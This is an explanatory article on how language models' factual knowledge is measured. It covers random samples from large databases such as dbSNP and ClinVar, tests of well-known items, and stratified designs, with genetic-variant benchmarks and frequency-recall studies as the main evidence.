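# Measuring what language models know: random samples from very large entity pools and tests of known items

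## What does it mean to measure a model's knowledge by sampling from a pool?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. As it trains, it stores many facts in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To measure how much it has stored, researchers usually ask it questions with known answers and count the correct replies. A database, such as a catalogue of genes, films or diagnostic codes, can supply both the questions and the answers. When there are millions of records, the obvious way to choose among them is at random.

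Lu and Cosgun (2025) applied this procedure to genetics in *Boosting GPT models for genomics analysis*. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to name the gene for random variants from ClinVar, a public archive of clinically relevant variants, and each model got fewer than 2% right. This is puzzling because GPTKB, a collection of statements that researchers extracted from OpenAI's model GPT-4.1, holds more than two dozen statements about the DNA change that causes sickle cell disease, catalogued as rs334. They include the right gene, the right disease, the pattern of inheritance and the exact position on chromosome 11. The comparison is loose, since GPT-4.1 is a later model than the two tested. But GPT-4o alone shows a similar gap, since it did far better on variants in ten well-studied genes, at least when the question gave the variant's position.

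Both findings can be correct, because they concern different quantities.

### Closed-book questions and templates

A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its trained weights, without search or tools. In the test that *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) describes, for example, the model receives only the question. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) says the purpose is to isolate stored knowledge from external aids. Without that restriction, a test can measure the aid instead. When Lu and Cosgun connected GPT-4o to a searchable index of 190 million variant annotations, it answered every field correctly on their test samples. This is good evidence about the index and the search, but little evidence about what GPT-4o had stored.

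Test makers turn database records into questions using a template, which is a fixed sentence with a gap for the name of an entity. An entity is anything that questions can be asked about, such as a gene, a film or a person. In *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025) used the template "Which gene is SNP … associated with?" A SNP, or single nucleotide polymorphism, is a variant that affects one letter of DNA. They made one question from each of 100 records by filling the gap with the variant's name, and took the gene in the record as the answer.

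Writing questions from templates scales well. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 423 templates to make 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics. They still had to do some cleaning by hand, dropping attributes that change over time and adding details such as a book's year of publication where a title could mean several books. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) also prefers templated questions for controlled experiments, because their uniform wording separates the difficulty of the phrasing from the difficulty of recalling the fact.

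A question template tests knowledge narrowly, since a model may hold twenty facts about an entity and miss the one that the template targets. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, call this an availability bias, because predefined questions can only reveal knowledge that the designer thought to ask about.

### Variants, rsIDs and coordinates

A genetic variant is a difference from the reference genome at a particular place. In the sickle-cell variant, an A replaces a T in the gene HBB, so the amino acid valine replaces glutamic acid in haemoglobin. Tests refer to such a variant in one of two ways.

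An rsID, here rs334, is the "rs" number that the US database dbSNP assigns to a place in the genome and a type of variant, rather than to a single change. The entry for rs334 in dbSNP's *Reference SNP (rs) Report* (2022) covers three possible substitutions at the same position, and three older rsIDs now redirect to it. dbSNP keeps the same number when researchers revise the reference genome.

A genomic coordinate gives the chromosome and the position along it. The sickle-cell variant is at chr11:5227002 in the reference version GRCh38 but at chr11:5248232 in the earlier GRCh37. *MRanalysis*, a paper on software for genetic studies, recommends rsIDs for large studies because coordinates differ between reference versions.

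Whether a question identifies a variant by its rsID or its coordinate affects what knowledge it tests. The number in rs334 gives no clue to chromosome 11 or haemoglobin, so a model can link the rsID to the gene only if it has stored that link. A coordinate, however, gives the variant's location. Lu and Cosgun asked questions such as "Provide corresponding gene name for variant chr2:96799611 in GRCh38", and anyone who knows roughly where genes lie on chromosome 2 has a fair chance of answering correctly without having met the variant. A good score on coordinate questions may therefore reflect a rough map of the genome more than knowledge of individual variants.

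Arbitrary identifiers are also easy to get wrong, even for famous entities. GPTKB's entry for rs334 gives the correct coordinate, but its ClinVar link ends in 17661, while ClinVar's *Genomic variation as it relates to human health* lists the variant as 15333.

### From the pool to the sample

The pool is the full list of entities from which test items could be drawn. Pools of genetic variants are very large. The conference abstract *Leveraging dbSNP for Screening Rare and Novel Genetic Variants* puts dbSNP at more than a billion variants, over 90% of them rare. ClinVar is much smaller, with about 2.9 million variants when Lu and Cosgun used it.

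Test makers seldom sample from the whole pool. They first remove records that would make bad questions, and the remaining records are the sampling frame. For their gene question, Shang and colleagues excluded every variant that the database linked to no gene or to more than one, so their score doesn't measure knowledge of the many variants that lie between genes. Giordano and Razniewski drew 10,000 Wikipedia titles at random, but only from articles with at least 2,000 characters of text and at least ten statements in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. A language model then rated each candidate for informativeness, ambiguity and suitability, and they dropped those that scored below 3 out of 5 on any of the three. The result is a random sample of only the fairly well-documented Wikipedia entries.

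Here, a random sample is one in which every entity in the frame has the same chance of selection. A test of known items instead uses entities chosen because people already write or ask about them. *ChatTogoVar* (Mitsuhashi, Fujiwara and Yamaguchi, 2026), for example, combined 30 rsIDs cited in publications from 2023 onward with 50 templates to make 1,500 questions. "Known" means known to people, and a model may still lack the facts. In the same study, GPT-4o placed rs34637584, a variant in the gene LRRK2 with an established link to Parkinson's disease, in a different gene.

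A stratified design lies between these designs. The test maker ranks the entities by popularity, using a count that stands in for how often each appears in training text. The test maker then divides the ranking into strata, or groups of similar popularity, and samples and reports each one separately. Sun and colleagues measured popularity by views or votes where they could get them, and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or works. They cut each ranking into head, torso and tail so that each held a third of the total popularity. For titles in the film database IMDb, the head had 767 titles, the torso 4,113 and the tail more than 7.5 million. At these sizes, a random sample of 100 titles would include nothing from the head or torso about 94% of the time.

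Variants are probably similar. A natural measure of a variant's popularity is the number of publications that mention it; dbSNP lists 112 for rs334. Mitsuhashi and colleagues compare the more than 800 million variants in TogoVar, a Japanese database, with the roughly 2 million that an automated search of the literature could identify. Even if TogoVar contains all 2 million, only about one in every four or five random samples of 100 variants would include any from the literature. This largely explains how a model can describe rs334 at length and still fail nearly every question in a random test.

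A score should be read against the guess rate, which is the share of questions that could be answered correctly without knowing the specific fact. The guess rate varies widely between templates, even within one benchmark. Shang and colleagues also asked which chromosome a variant lies on. That question has only 24 possible answers, and always replying "chromosome 1", the longest, would be right roughly one time in twelve. Another question asked whether a certain protein activates or represses a gene, and random guessing gets half of those answers right. When the answer is one gene among some 20,000, a blind guess almost never succeeds. A score of 8% would therefore be very weak evidence of knowledge on the chromosome question but considerable evidence on the gene question.

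### Three quantities with one name

People use the phrase "what the model knows" for at least three quantities.

Pool-wide accuracy is the share of correct answers when every entity in the sampling frame counts equally. The sickle-cell variant counts as much as a variant reported only once, by a single laboratory. A random sample estimates this accuracy directly.

Use-weighted accuracy counts each entity in proportion to how often people ask about it. The direct way to estimate it is to sample the questions people ask, but Sun and colleagues point out that the companies behind the main language models and search engines do not publish their query logs. A stratified test can estimate it indirectly if someone can estimate how people's questions divide among the strata. Known items come closer to people's interests than a random sample does, but thirty equally weighted variants are not a sample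 of what people ask. Even a set of popular questions can be unrepresentative. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a closed-book set of 2,104 questions that reflect widespread user interest, but its makers chose questions that a group of open-source models found hard, so a model's score on the set is likely to fall below its success rate on the questions people ask.

A model that knows only a tiny share of a huge pool can still know a large number of facts. One per cent of ClinVar would be about 29,000 variants. A test maker can estimate this number for one question about one pool by testing a random sample, adjusting the share of correct answers for guesses, and multiplying it by the size of the sampling frame. This method cannot give the total number of facts a model has stored, because no pool lists every fact. Sun and colleagues note that even the largest knowledge graphs, databases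 that store facts as links between entities, are sparse on unpopular subjects.

Estimating how much a model knows in total requires open-ended elicitation, in which the model supplies the subjects. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, asked GPT-4.1 for everything it knew about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about each entity named in its answer, and so on through ten rounds. rs334 has an entry because the procedure reached it through the gene HBB. The run produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities, and in an automated check of 1,000 random statements, 75.5% were true. That suggests about 75 million true statements, though some repeat each other and the model may hold many facts that the procedure never reached.

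### A biased estimate and a correct estimate of the wrong quantity

An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the same procedure would differ from the true value. With accurate scoring, a model's accuracy on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy across the whole pool. One draw of 100 variants may score above the pool's accuracy and another below it, but the average over many draws approaches the true figure. The near-zero scores on random variants therefore reflect accuracy that really is close to zero across the pool, not an effect of random selection.

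Suppose, for comparison, that someone draws towns at random from a national register and finds that almost none has an underground railway. This is a sound estimate of the share of towns with one, but it would seriously underestimate the share of people who live in a place with one, because people cluster in a few large cities. The error would come from reading a figure about towns as a figure about people, not from the sampling.

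A random sample understates a model's knowledge only when someone reads the result as the total number of facts the model holds or as use-weighted accuracy, which weights each entry by how often people ask about it. How far it understates use-weighted accuracy has to be measured, because it depends on how unevenly people's questions are spread across the pool and how much better the model does on popular entries. If people asked about every entry equally often, the sample accuracy and the use-weighted accuracy would be the same.

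A random test can still be biased in other ways. Lu and Cosgun required an exact match for gene names, so a correct answer that used an older name for the gene would count as wrong and lower the score. Lucky guesses bias the score upwards if the aim is to measure how many facts the model knows rather than how many questions it answers correctly. A known-item score becomes badly biased, usually upwards, when someone presents it as the accuracy for the whole pool.

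Better scoring or better sampling can correct a biased estimate. An unbiased estimate of the wrong quantity requires a different study design, and a larger sample would not help. Testing ten thousand random variants instead of a hundred would make the pool-wide estimate more precise, but it would bring the estimate no closer to the share of people's questions that the model can answer.

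## What have tests on genetic variants found, random and well studied?

### How many variants appear in print

A random draw from dbSNP consists almost entirely of variants that no paper mentions. Phan, Zhang and colleagues count 1.1 billion distinct rsIDs in dbSNP in *The evolution of dbSNP* (2024). LitVar 2.0, a search engine for variants in the biomedical literature, had indexed about 15 million distinct variants by May 2023, according to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM's LitVar 2.0 Provides More Accurate & Comprehensive Way to Search* (2023). Even if all of them have rsIDs, they make up less than 1.4% of dbSNP.

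The share of variants discussed in prose is probably smaller still. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' figure of 2 million variants comes from the search tool PubTator3, which finds far fewer than LitVar 2.0. Part of the difference may be because LitVar 2.0 searches supplementary data as well as full text (Allot, Wei and Phan, 2023, *Tracking genetic variants in the biomedical literature using LitVar 2.0*). A supplementary spreadsheet can list thousands of variants without a sentence about any of them. Even by LitVar's count, a random sample of 100 rsIDs would contain on average only one or two variants that appear in the literature.

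ClinVar is smaller and closer to medical practice, but many of its entries are obscure too. The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs both databases. The front page of *ClinVar* shows 4,487,623 variants and 6,811,568 submissions, or about 1.5 submissions per variant. If every variant has at least one submission, at least 48% of them have exactly one.

ClinVar has grown by 55% since June 2024, the date of the release that Lu and Cosgun used, so a model's pool-wide accuracy can fall even if the model doesn't change. A model that knew 29,000 variants would have known 1% of the June 2024 release but would know only 0.65% of the present one.

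### Random variants in GeneTuring

The first version of GeneTuring, the benchmark of Shang and colleagues, dates from 2023 and had 12 tasks with 50 questions each. The September 2025 revision has 16 modules with 100 questions each, on the names, locations and functions of genes and on the alignment of DNA sequences. Two of the modules cover random variants, one with questions about their chromosomes and the other with questions about their genes. Shang and colleagues filtered variants by their number of genes only for the gene module, so the chromosome module comes closer to a sample of the whole pool.

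The researchers asked the newer models each question three times and graded all 48,000 answers by hand. An answer about a variant earned 1 point if it matched the database and 0 otherwise. They also recorded how often a model responded that it could not answer. For the overall ranking, they scored wholly wrong answers −1 instead of 0 and gave 0 for declining to answer, so a model that nearly always guesses wrongly ranks below one that always declines.

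The May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave wrong answers to almost all the questions about the location of variants. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives exact scores for earlier models, comparing its own system with published results on the first version of the benchmark. The table shows some of these scores, in per cent. GPT-2 dates from 2019, the ChatGPT version from January 2023, and Bing was then a new chatbot with web search.

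| Question | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | Bing | GeneGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which gene goes with this variant? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Which chromosome is this variant on? | 3 | 5 | 1 | 98 |
| Which chromosome is this gene on? | 1 | 9 | 61 | 66 |
| Which gene has this Ensembl identifier? | 0 | 0 | 85 | 100 |
| Which genes are related to this disease? | 0 | 31 | 84 | 66 |

GeneGPT looks up variants in a database, so its scores on them don't measure stored knowledge. Jin and colleagues gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, a few worked examples of queries to NCBI's databases. Whenever Codex writes a query followed by an arrow, a program pauses it, runs the query and adds the result to the text, then Codex continues. To find the gene for rs1241371358, for example, Codex requests dbSNP's summary of the variant and reads off the gene, LRRC23. The version in the table had two worked examples,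 one about alternative gene names and one about sequence alignment, and neither was about variants.

ChatGPT's 5% on the chromosome question is below the guess rate of about 8%. On the gene question, all six systems without a database connection scored zero. Yet these systems differ greatly in what they have stored about genetics. Asked which genes are related to a disease, GPT-2 named none of the right genes and ChatGPT named nearly a third. The variant questions could not show this difference. A test on which every model scores zero may estimate accuracy across the whole pool correctly, but it is little use for comparing models.

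The disease questions were also drawn at random, from OMIM, a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders whose entries summarise published research. Random sampling produces scores near zero when most of the pool is obscure, but a random OMIM disease is far better documented than a random rsID.

ChatGPT scored only 9% on the location of genes, surprisingly low compared with its score on diseases. The pool of genes may explain much of the gap. Shang and colleagues describe a random draw from the full list of annotated human genes, which includes many that do not code for proteins and that few people have studied. Anyone who has read about cancer genetics may know that TP53 is on chromosome 17, but a random draw will seldom pick a gene that well known.

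### Why web access helped with genes and not with variants

Shang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website, where it could search the web. Its performance on the two variant modules hardly changed. But in one of the gene modules, the task was to convert an Ensembl identifier, a code as arbitrary for a gene as an rsID is for a variant, into the gene's usual symbol. GPT-4o got 99% of these wrong without web search and 99% right with it.

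They suggest that gene names and identifiers are widely available online, while many SNPs are rare variants with little or no public documentation. They also suspect that GPT-4o's training data lacked the information.

The part about public availability does not fit their own results. They took the questions and answers from NCBI's public files, and SeqSnap, a system they built by connecting GPT-4o to NCBI's databases, answered every question in both variant modules correctly. Jin and colleagues got nearly the same result in 2023 with an older model. So the facts were online, but GPT-4o with web access failed to retrieve them. This is probably because web search works best on pages that people write about and link to, while the record of an obscure variant sits in a database among a billion others. A system that queries the right database directly avoids this problem.

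Rarity explains less than it may seem to, because the figure of over 90% rare variants in *Leveraging dbSNP for Screening Rare and Novel Genetic Variants in Disease* is based on how many people carry a variant, not how many papers discuss it. The Parkinson's variant rs34637584 is rare in this sense but is among the best-known variants in neurology. In the records that Mitsuhashi and colleagues reproduce, its frequency is about 4 in 10,000 in two large international collections and lower in Japanese collections. A common variant with no known effect may have no papers about it. The small share of dbSNP that LitVar and PubTator3 find in the literature supports the explanation better than the large share of rare variants does.

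The result for Ensembl identifiers also complicates the claim about training data. Shang and colleagues drew those 100 identifiers only from protein-coding genes, many of them well studied, and GPT-4o without the web still missed nearly all of them. A model can evidently fail on a familiar entity because the question uses an unfamiliar name for it. Questions about random rsIDs involve both an obscure variant and an arbitrary number, and a score near zero doesn't show how much each contributes to the failure.

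### Ten famous genes

Lu and Cosgun's experiment comes closer to separating these difficulties, because they varied both how well known the gene was and how they identified the variant. They tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked each model to name a variant's gene and, separately, the condition that ClinVar lists for the variant. Each question identified the variant by either its coordinate or its rsID.

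The scores below 2% on the gene question came from three random sets of 100 variants from all of ClinVar. Lu and Cosgun report no exception for coordinates, so the location did not help much. The human genome has roughly one protein-coding gene for every 150,000 letters of DNA, so knowing the chromosome is not nearly enough to identify the gene. A model also needs to know fairly precisely where genes lie.

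Lu and Cosgun then drew three more sets of 100 variants, only from the ten most studied human genes: TP53, TNF, EGFR, VEGFA, APOE, IL6, TGFB1, MTHFR, ESR1 and AKT1. They reasoned that the models' training data was more likely to include information about these genes. Given coordinates, GPT-4 named the right gene in 48.7% of cases and GPT-4o in 68%.

It would be natural to conclude that the models know many of the variants in famous genes. But a much simpler strategy would produce similar scores. The ten genes lie on only six chromosomes:

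- chromosome 1: MTHFR
- chromosome 6: TNF, VEGFA and ESR1
- chromosome 7: EGFR and IL6
- chromosome 14: AKT1
- chromosome 17: TP53
- chromosome 19: APOE and TGFB1

Someone could ignore the position, look only at the chromosome and always name the most studied gene on it. The list contains the ten most studied genes of all, so it includes the most studied gene on each of these six chromosomes. This strategy would therefore be right for every variant in six of the ten genes, and would score 60% if the test variants were spread evenly over the ten. The real figure could well be higher, since laboratories routinely examine TP53 and EGFR in cancer patients and have probably submitted many variants in them.

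The same strategy would rarely succeed on random ClinVar variants, because it could give only 24 different answers, one for each chromosome, and the pool covers thousands of genes. It would therefore do badly on the random sets and well on the famous ones, as the two models did, without any knowledge of individual variants.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o may not have worked this way. GPT-4 scored below 60%, and GPT-4o may well have stored where TP53 begins and ends. The rise from under 2% to 68% is good evidence that the models connect places in the genome with famous genes far better than with ordinary ones, but it is weak evidence about whether they know the variants themselves.

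The variants in these sets are not necessarily well known either. Lu and Cosgun chose famous genes, then drew variants within them at random. TP53 has an enormous literature, but a particular TP53 variant may be in ClinVar because of one report from one laboratory. A test of well-known variants would have to select variants by their own popularity.

### The same variants by rsID

When Lu and Cosgun gave rsIDs instead of coordinates, accuracy stayed low even for the ten famous genes. A model that had stored the link between each rsID and its gene would have done well on both kinds of question. The large gap in accuracy suggests that most correct answers to coordinate questions came from knowledge of genes or guesses about them.

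Models that scored low on rsIDs may still have known some of the variants under other names. Doctors and biologists often refer to a variant by the change it makes in a protein. The Parkinson's variant rs34637584, for instance, replaces glycine with serine at position 2019 of the LRRK2 protein, and papers commonly call it G2019S. A model could know a great deal about G2019S but fail to connect it with rs34637584.

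Lu and Cosgun's attempts to train GPT-4 also suggest that the form of the number matters. In one experiment, they trained it to give the rsIDs of 300 variants from their coordinates, with ten repetitions of each, and its accuracy was 64%. When they replaced each rsID with a word that the model processes as a single token, the unit in which language models read and write text, accuracy rose to 99%. A language model usually has to produce a long number as several tokens, and one wrong token makes the answer wrong. The experiment required the model to write rsIDs rather than read them, so it is only indirect evidence about questions that supply the rsID.

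Both untrained models did badly on questions about medical conditions, whether variants were identified by coordinates or rsIDs, but the training experiments reveal a problem with these questions. After training on ClinVar's condition field, GPT-4 scored 54% by answering "not provided" every time, which means that ClinVar listed no condition for about half of those variants. If the tests of the untrained models contained a similar share of such entries, even a model that knew the variant well would have been marked wrong for naming a disease. Gaps in ClinVar may therefore explain part of the models' low scores on conditions.

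### Variants that someone chose

Mitsuhashi and colleagues took their 30 rsIDs from published literature. In April 2025 they compared GPT-4o with ChatTogoVar, their own system, which looks up the rsID in the Japanese database TogoVar and adds the record to GPT-4o's instructions. Two specialists rated the answers to 150 of the 1,500 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy scores averaged 2.35 out of 10 without the database record and 7.94 with it. The same model wrote both sets of answers from nearly the same instructions, so its low score without the record was mostly due to missing facts.

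The rating of 2.35 out of 10 cannot be compared with the 2% that Lu and Cosgun found for random variants, because it does not mean that 23.5% of the answers were correct. For rs34637584, GPT-4o gave the wrong gene, PTEN, which is connected with tumours, and then described a tumour syndrome unrelated to the variant. Mitsuhashi and colleagues saw similar errors elsewhere, in which a wrong gene at the start made the rest of the answer wrong.

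The specialists also rated completeness, logic, clarity and support from evidence, for a total of up to 50 points. GPT-4o's average total also varied with the type of question. It was lowest, at 18.6, for basic information, which includes the variant's gene and location, and highest, at 28.7, for questions about databases and software. Someone who has never heard of a variant can still give a sensible answer to a question about which programs could analyse it. Fluent writing also earned points whether or not the facts were right. Logic and clarity together made up 13.6 of the 22.3 points GPT-4o averaged over all questions.

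The result depended heavily on who rated the answers. GPT-4o gave its own answers to all 1,500 questions 5.92 for accuracy, while the specialists gave the subset they rated 2.35. Based on its own ratings alone, GPT-4o would have seemed to know these variants moderately well. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour its own work. It may also be unable to recognise a wrong gene if it doesn't know the right one.

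Mitsuhashi and colleagues did not rank the candidate variants by number of citations, so a variant with a single recent mention could qualify. Their 30 variants may therefore include some that few specialists would recognise, alongside well-known ones like rs34637584.

In *Precision Grounding*, Du, Nagy and colleagues (2025) obtained much higher ratings, but under different conditions. Experts selected 50 variants to represent a range of mutation types, degrees of harmfulness and amounts of available information, rather than for being well known. GPT-4o then wrote a summary of each variant for doctors, once with web search and once with records from ClinVar and two related databases. A genetics expert rated the summaries' accuracy at 4.02 out of 5 with web search and 4.76 with the records.

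Neither score measures closed-book knowledge. The web result contrasts with GeneTuring, where web access hardly helped with random variants. Web search may work better for variants that experts would choose, because more of them have pages that a search can find. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the two studies used very different tasks and scales. Search was still unreliable on the chosen variants, and GPT-4o sometimes summarised the wrong variant.

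A preliminary round with ten of the variants was closer to a closed-book test. Du and colleagues compared four models and note that three of them, OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, could not search the web at the time. These models date from mid-2024 to early 2025. Without database records, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.5 out of 5 for accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.1.

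These ratings are hard to compare with GPT-4o's 2.35 out of 10 in the Japanese study because the scales measure different things. Du and colleagues rated completeness separately, so a cautious summary that left out most of the facts could still receive a high mark for accuracy. Their lowest possible mark was 1, not 0. A summary can also be partly right because the model knows about the gene, or because it guessed correctly among the few categories of harmfulness. With only ten variants, one or two bad summaries could shift an average noticeably.

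### Variants that affect drug treatment

The clearest sign that models have stored some rsIDs comes from pharmacogenetics, the study of how genes affect a person's response to drugs. In *PGxQA*, Keat, Venkatesh and colleagues generated more than 110,000 questions, nearly all from the database of a consortium that writes prescribing guidelines. They tested five models from 2024 on a subset that covered the genes roughly evenly. The pool is tiny compared with dbSNP and consists of versions of genes that matter for common medicines.

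In one group of questions, the model had to list the rsIDs that define a named version of a gene. For the version of CFTR called F1052V, for example, the right answer is rs150212784. Some versions combine several variants, so Keat and colleagues measured both precision (the share of the model's rsIDs that were right) and recall (the share of the right rsIDs that the model gave). GPT-4o averaged 26% precision and 22% recall.

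These scores are poor for a doctor's assistant but far better than guessing would produce. The odds of guessing a nine-digit number such as rs150212784 are negligible, so GPT-4o must have stored some links between rsIDs and important variants. The scores may overstate how many versions of a gene it could identify, because different versions can share a variant and a model that always gives the gene's best-known rsIDs will sometimes be partly right.

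GPT-4o did much better when the question and the answer both used familiar names. When the question of which genes to test before prescribing a certain drug was phrased as a doctor might ask it, GPT-4o named 94% of the right genes on average, but only 60% of the genes it named were right. When the question was phrased as a researcher might ask it, the model named 84% of the right genes, and 81% of the genes it named were right. Keat and colleagues suggest that drugs and genes have a longer and more varied written record than individual versions of genes, many of which scientists have named only recently. They add that much of the information about those versions is in tables, which language models handle less well than prose.

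They also collected real questions sent to a pharmacogenetics database and a hospital's advice service. Four experts rated GPT-4o's answers to 15 of these at 3.9 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 4.9 for answers written by people. Fifteen questions give only a rough indication, and a few of GPT-4o's answers were badly wrong, including dangerous advice about a drug for liver-transplant patients. But this is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring use-weighted accuracy, and the score is much better than the results on rsIDs would suggest. Real questions tend to be about a patient, a drug and a well-known gene, and seldom require reciting an identifier.

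None of the six studies selected rsIDs by how often papers cite them, so none gives a direct figure for the most famous variants. The models they tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, since the newest, DeepSeek R1, came out in January 2025. Keat and colleagues' results give a mixed hint about how newer models might do. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, recall on the doctor's question about drugs and genes rose from 72% to 94%. Recall of rsIDs rose only from 21% to 22%, though precision rose from 18% to 26%.

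## Why does a model know some entries in a pool and not others?

GPT-4o could recite some of the rsIDs that define versions of drug-related genes, but it could name the gene for hardly any random ClinVar variant. Such differences arise mainly from how often the training text states a fact. Researchers have found this link between frequency and recall for trivia questions, medical and biological codes, and genes. For trivia and invented biographies, they have also tested it by removing or adding training text.

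### How repetition stores a fact

A language model trains by predicting the next token in its training text, and its weights change slightly after each batch of predictions. If a batch includes a sentence that places rs334 in the gene HBB, the change makes "HBB" slightly more likely after similar words. Later batches on other subjects partly undo this change.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studied how models gain and lose facts during pretraining, the long stage in which a model learns from general text. Each encounter with a fact raised the probability the model gave it, and later training eroded that gain, quickly at first and then more slowly. A fact therefore tends to last only if it appears again in the training text before most of the gain is lost.

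Exact copies seem to help less than varied wording. Chang and colleagues found that models trained on duplicated text forgot faster. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty invented facts one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 36.8% of questions about the first nineteen facts if it had trained on varied examples of each, but only 2.9% if it had trained on one repeated statement of each. A model may therefore remember a variant better if twenty papers discuss it in their own words than if twenty websites copy its database record.

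### Why mentions are so uneven

The makers of a database usually aim for completeness. dbSNP accepts new variants whether or not anyone will write about them. Authors choose subjects for other reasons, such as a disease they treat or a gene that interests them because of earlier papers. A pool can therefore grow by millions of entries while nearly everything written is still about the same few.

The resulting counts often roughly follow Zipf's law, in which a few items account for a large share of all uses and most items are rare. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, found this pattern in two standard vocabularies. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) lists the signs and symptoms of disease, and the Gene Ontology describes what gene products do and where in the cell they do it. Curators had never used 40.4%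 of the HPO terms to describe a disease, or 54.4% of the Gene Ontology's terms for places in the cell to describe a protein. Hier and colleagues call these unused regions "ontology deserts".

General knowledge is similarly uneven. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) reduced Wikidata to 46 million statements whose subjects all had Wikipedia pages. Even in this subset, more than 4 million of the 10.5 million entities appeared only once or twice, while about 530,000 appeared more than 16 times. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar long tail in 7.4 trillion tokens of text used to train the open OLMo models.

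### Counting documents and page views

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with their training text. For a question such as which city Dante was born in, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these mentions, they ran a program that recognises entities over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks. They then gave several families of open models closed-book questions from the standard collections TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

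BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when roughly ten training documents mentioned both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. With 10,000 such documents, it answered more than 55% correctly. These counts only roughly measure how many documents help answer a question. In a check of 300 documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Such errors usually make the measured relationship weaker, so the true one may be stronger.

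Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention only the entity in the question. This count no longer predicted the models' accuracy among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A particular fact about an entity can therefore be obscure even when the entity is well known.

Assembling the training text differently may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared the document counts for each TriviaQA question across five large collections of text. The rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means the questions rank in the same order. This suggests that models from different companies will tend to miss the same entries.

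Companies often keep their training text secret, so Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure an entity's popularity. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, from random Wikidata statements of 16 types. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% correctly overall, but its best version got only 19% right on the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities.

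The correlation between page views and correct answers was only about 0.4 for that version and about 0.1 for one of the smallest models. Part of the reason is that page views measure interest in the subject of a question, not how often people write down the answer. Accuracy also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. On questions about which country something belongs to, accuracy was high and barely changed with popularity, probably because a name often suggests the country. Popularity made a clear difference on questions about a film's director, where the answer is much harder to guess. Some of the 19% on obscure entities may therefore reflect good guesses.

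### Testing a whole list of codes

Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* by asking for codes that nobody could work out from a name. In the Gene Ontology, for example, the code for "kidney development" is GO:0001822. They gave each model all 42,854 terms in the ontology, one at a time, and asked for the code. An answer counted only if every digit was right, so the guess rate was close to zero. Because they tested every term, the score is the accuracy for the whole pool rather than an estimate from a sample.

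The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right code for 12.7% of the terms. This is a low score, but it means the model had stored about 5,400 arbitrary seven-digit codes, surely far more than most biologists know by heart.

Bombieri and colleagues ran the same test on three other lists: ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases; Uberon, a vocabulary of anatomy; and a sample of Wikidata entries chosen to cover different levels of popularity.

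| List | Terms tested | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct | Codes GPT-4 gave correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10, short codes only | 11,494 | 24.9% | 37.5% | about 4,300 |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 6.1% | 12.7% | about 5,400 |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0.4% | 1.3% | about 200 |
| Wikidata sample | 30,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | about 220 |

The ICD-10 score of 37.5% is about three times the Gene Ontology score, but it comes from a much narrower set of entries. To save money, Bombieri and colleagues kept only those of the 73,201 ICD-10 codes with at most four digits, which stand for broader diseases. If GPT-4 knew none of the longer codes, its score on the full list would be 5.9%. The true figure is probably higher, but it could reach 37.5% only if the model knew the specific codes as well as the broad ones.

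The Wikidata result shows that a popular database can have obscure codes. People often write about the things Wikidata describes, but they seldom print its codes beside the names. Bombieri and colleagues found that fewer web pages contained both the name and the code of a typical Wikidata entry than those of a typical ICD-10 or Gene Ontology term.

To see which codes the models knew, the researchers searched Google for pages that contained both a term and its code. They used the number of pages as a measure of popularity and sorted the terms of the Gene Ontology and of ICD-10 into 50 groups each, from almost no pages to tens of thousands. Accuracy rose with popularity almost without interruption. GPT-4 got every code right in some of the most popular groups of Gene Ontology terms, and more than 80% right in some of the most popular ICD-10 groups. The overall score on the Gene Ontology was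 only 12.7% because the least popular groups contained far more terms than the most popular ones.

The rank correlation between a group's web frequency and GPT-4's accuracy was 0.98 for the Gene Ontology and 0.92 for ICD-10. These correlations are based on group averages, so they are little help in predicting whether the model knows a single term. Suppose a model knows 40% of the codes in the least frequent group, 50% in the next and 60% in the most frequent. The rank correlation would be 1, but nobody could tell from a term's group whether the model knows its code.

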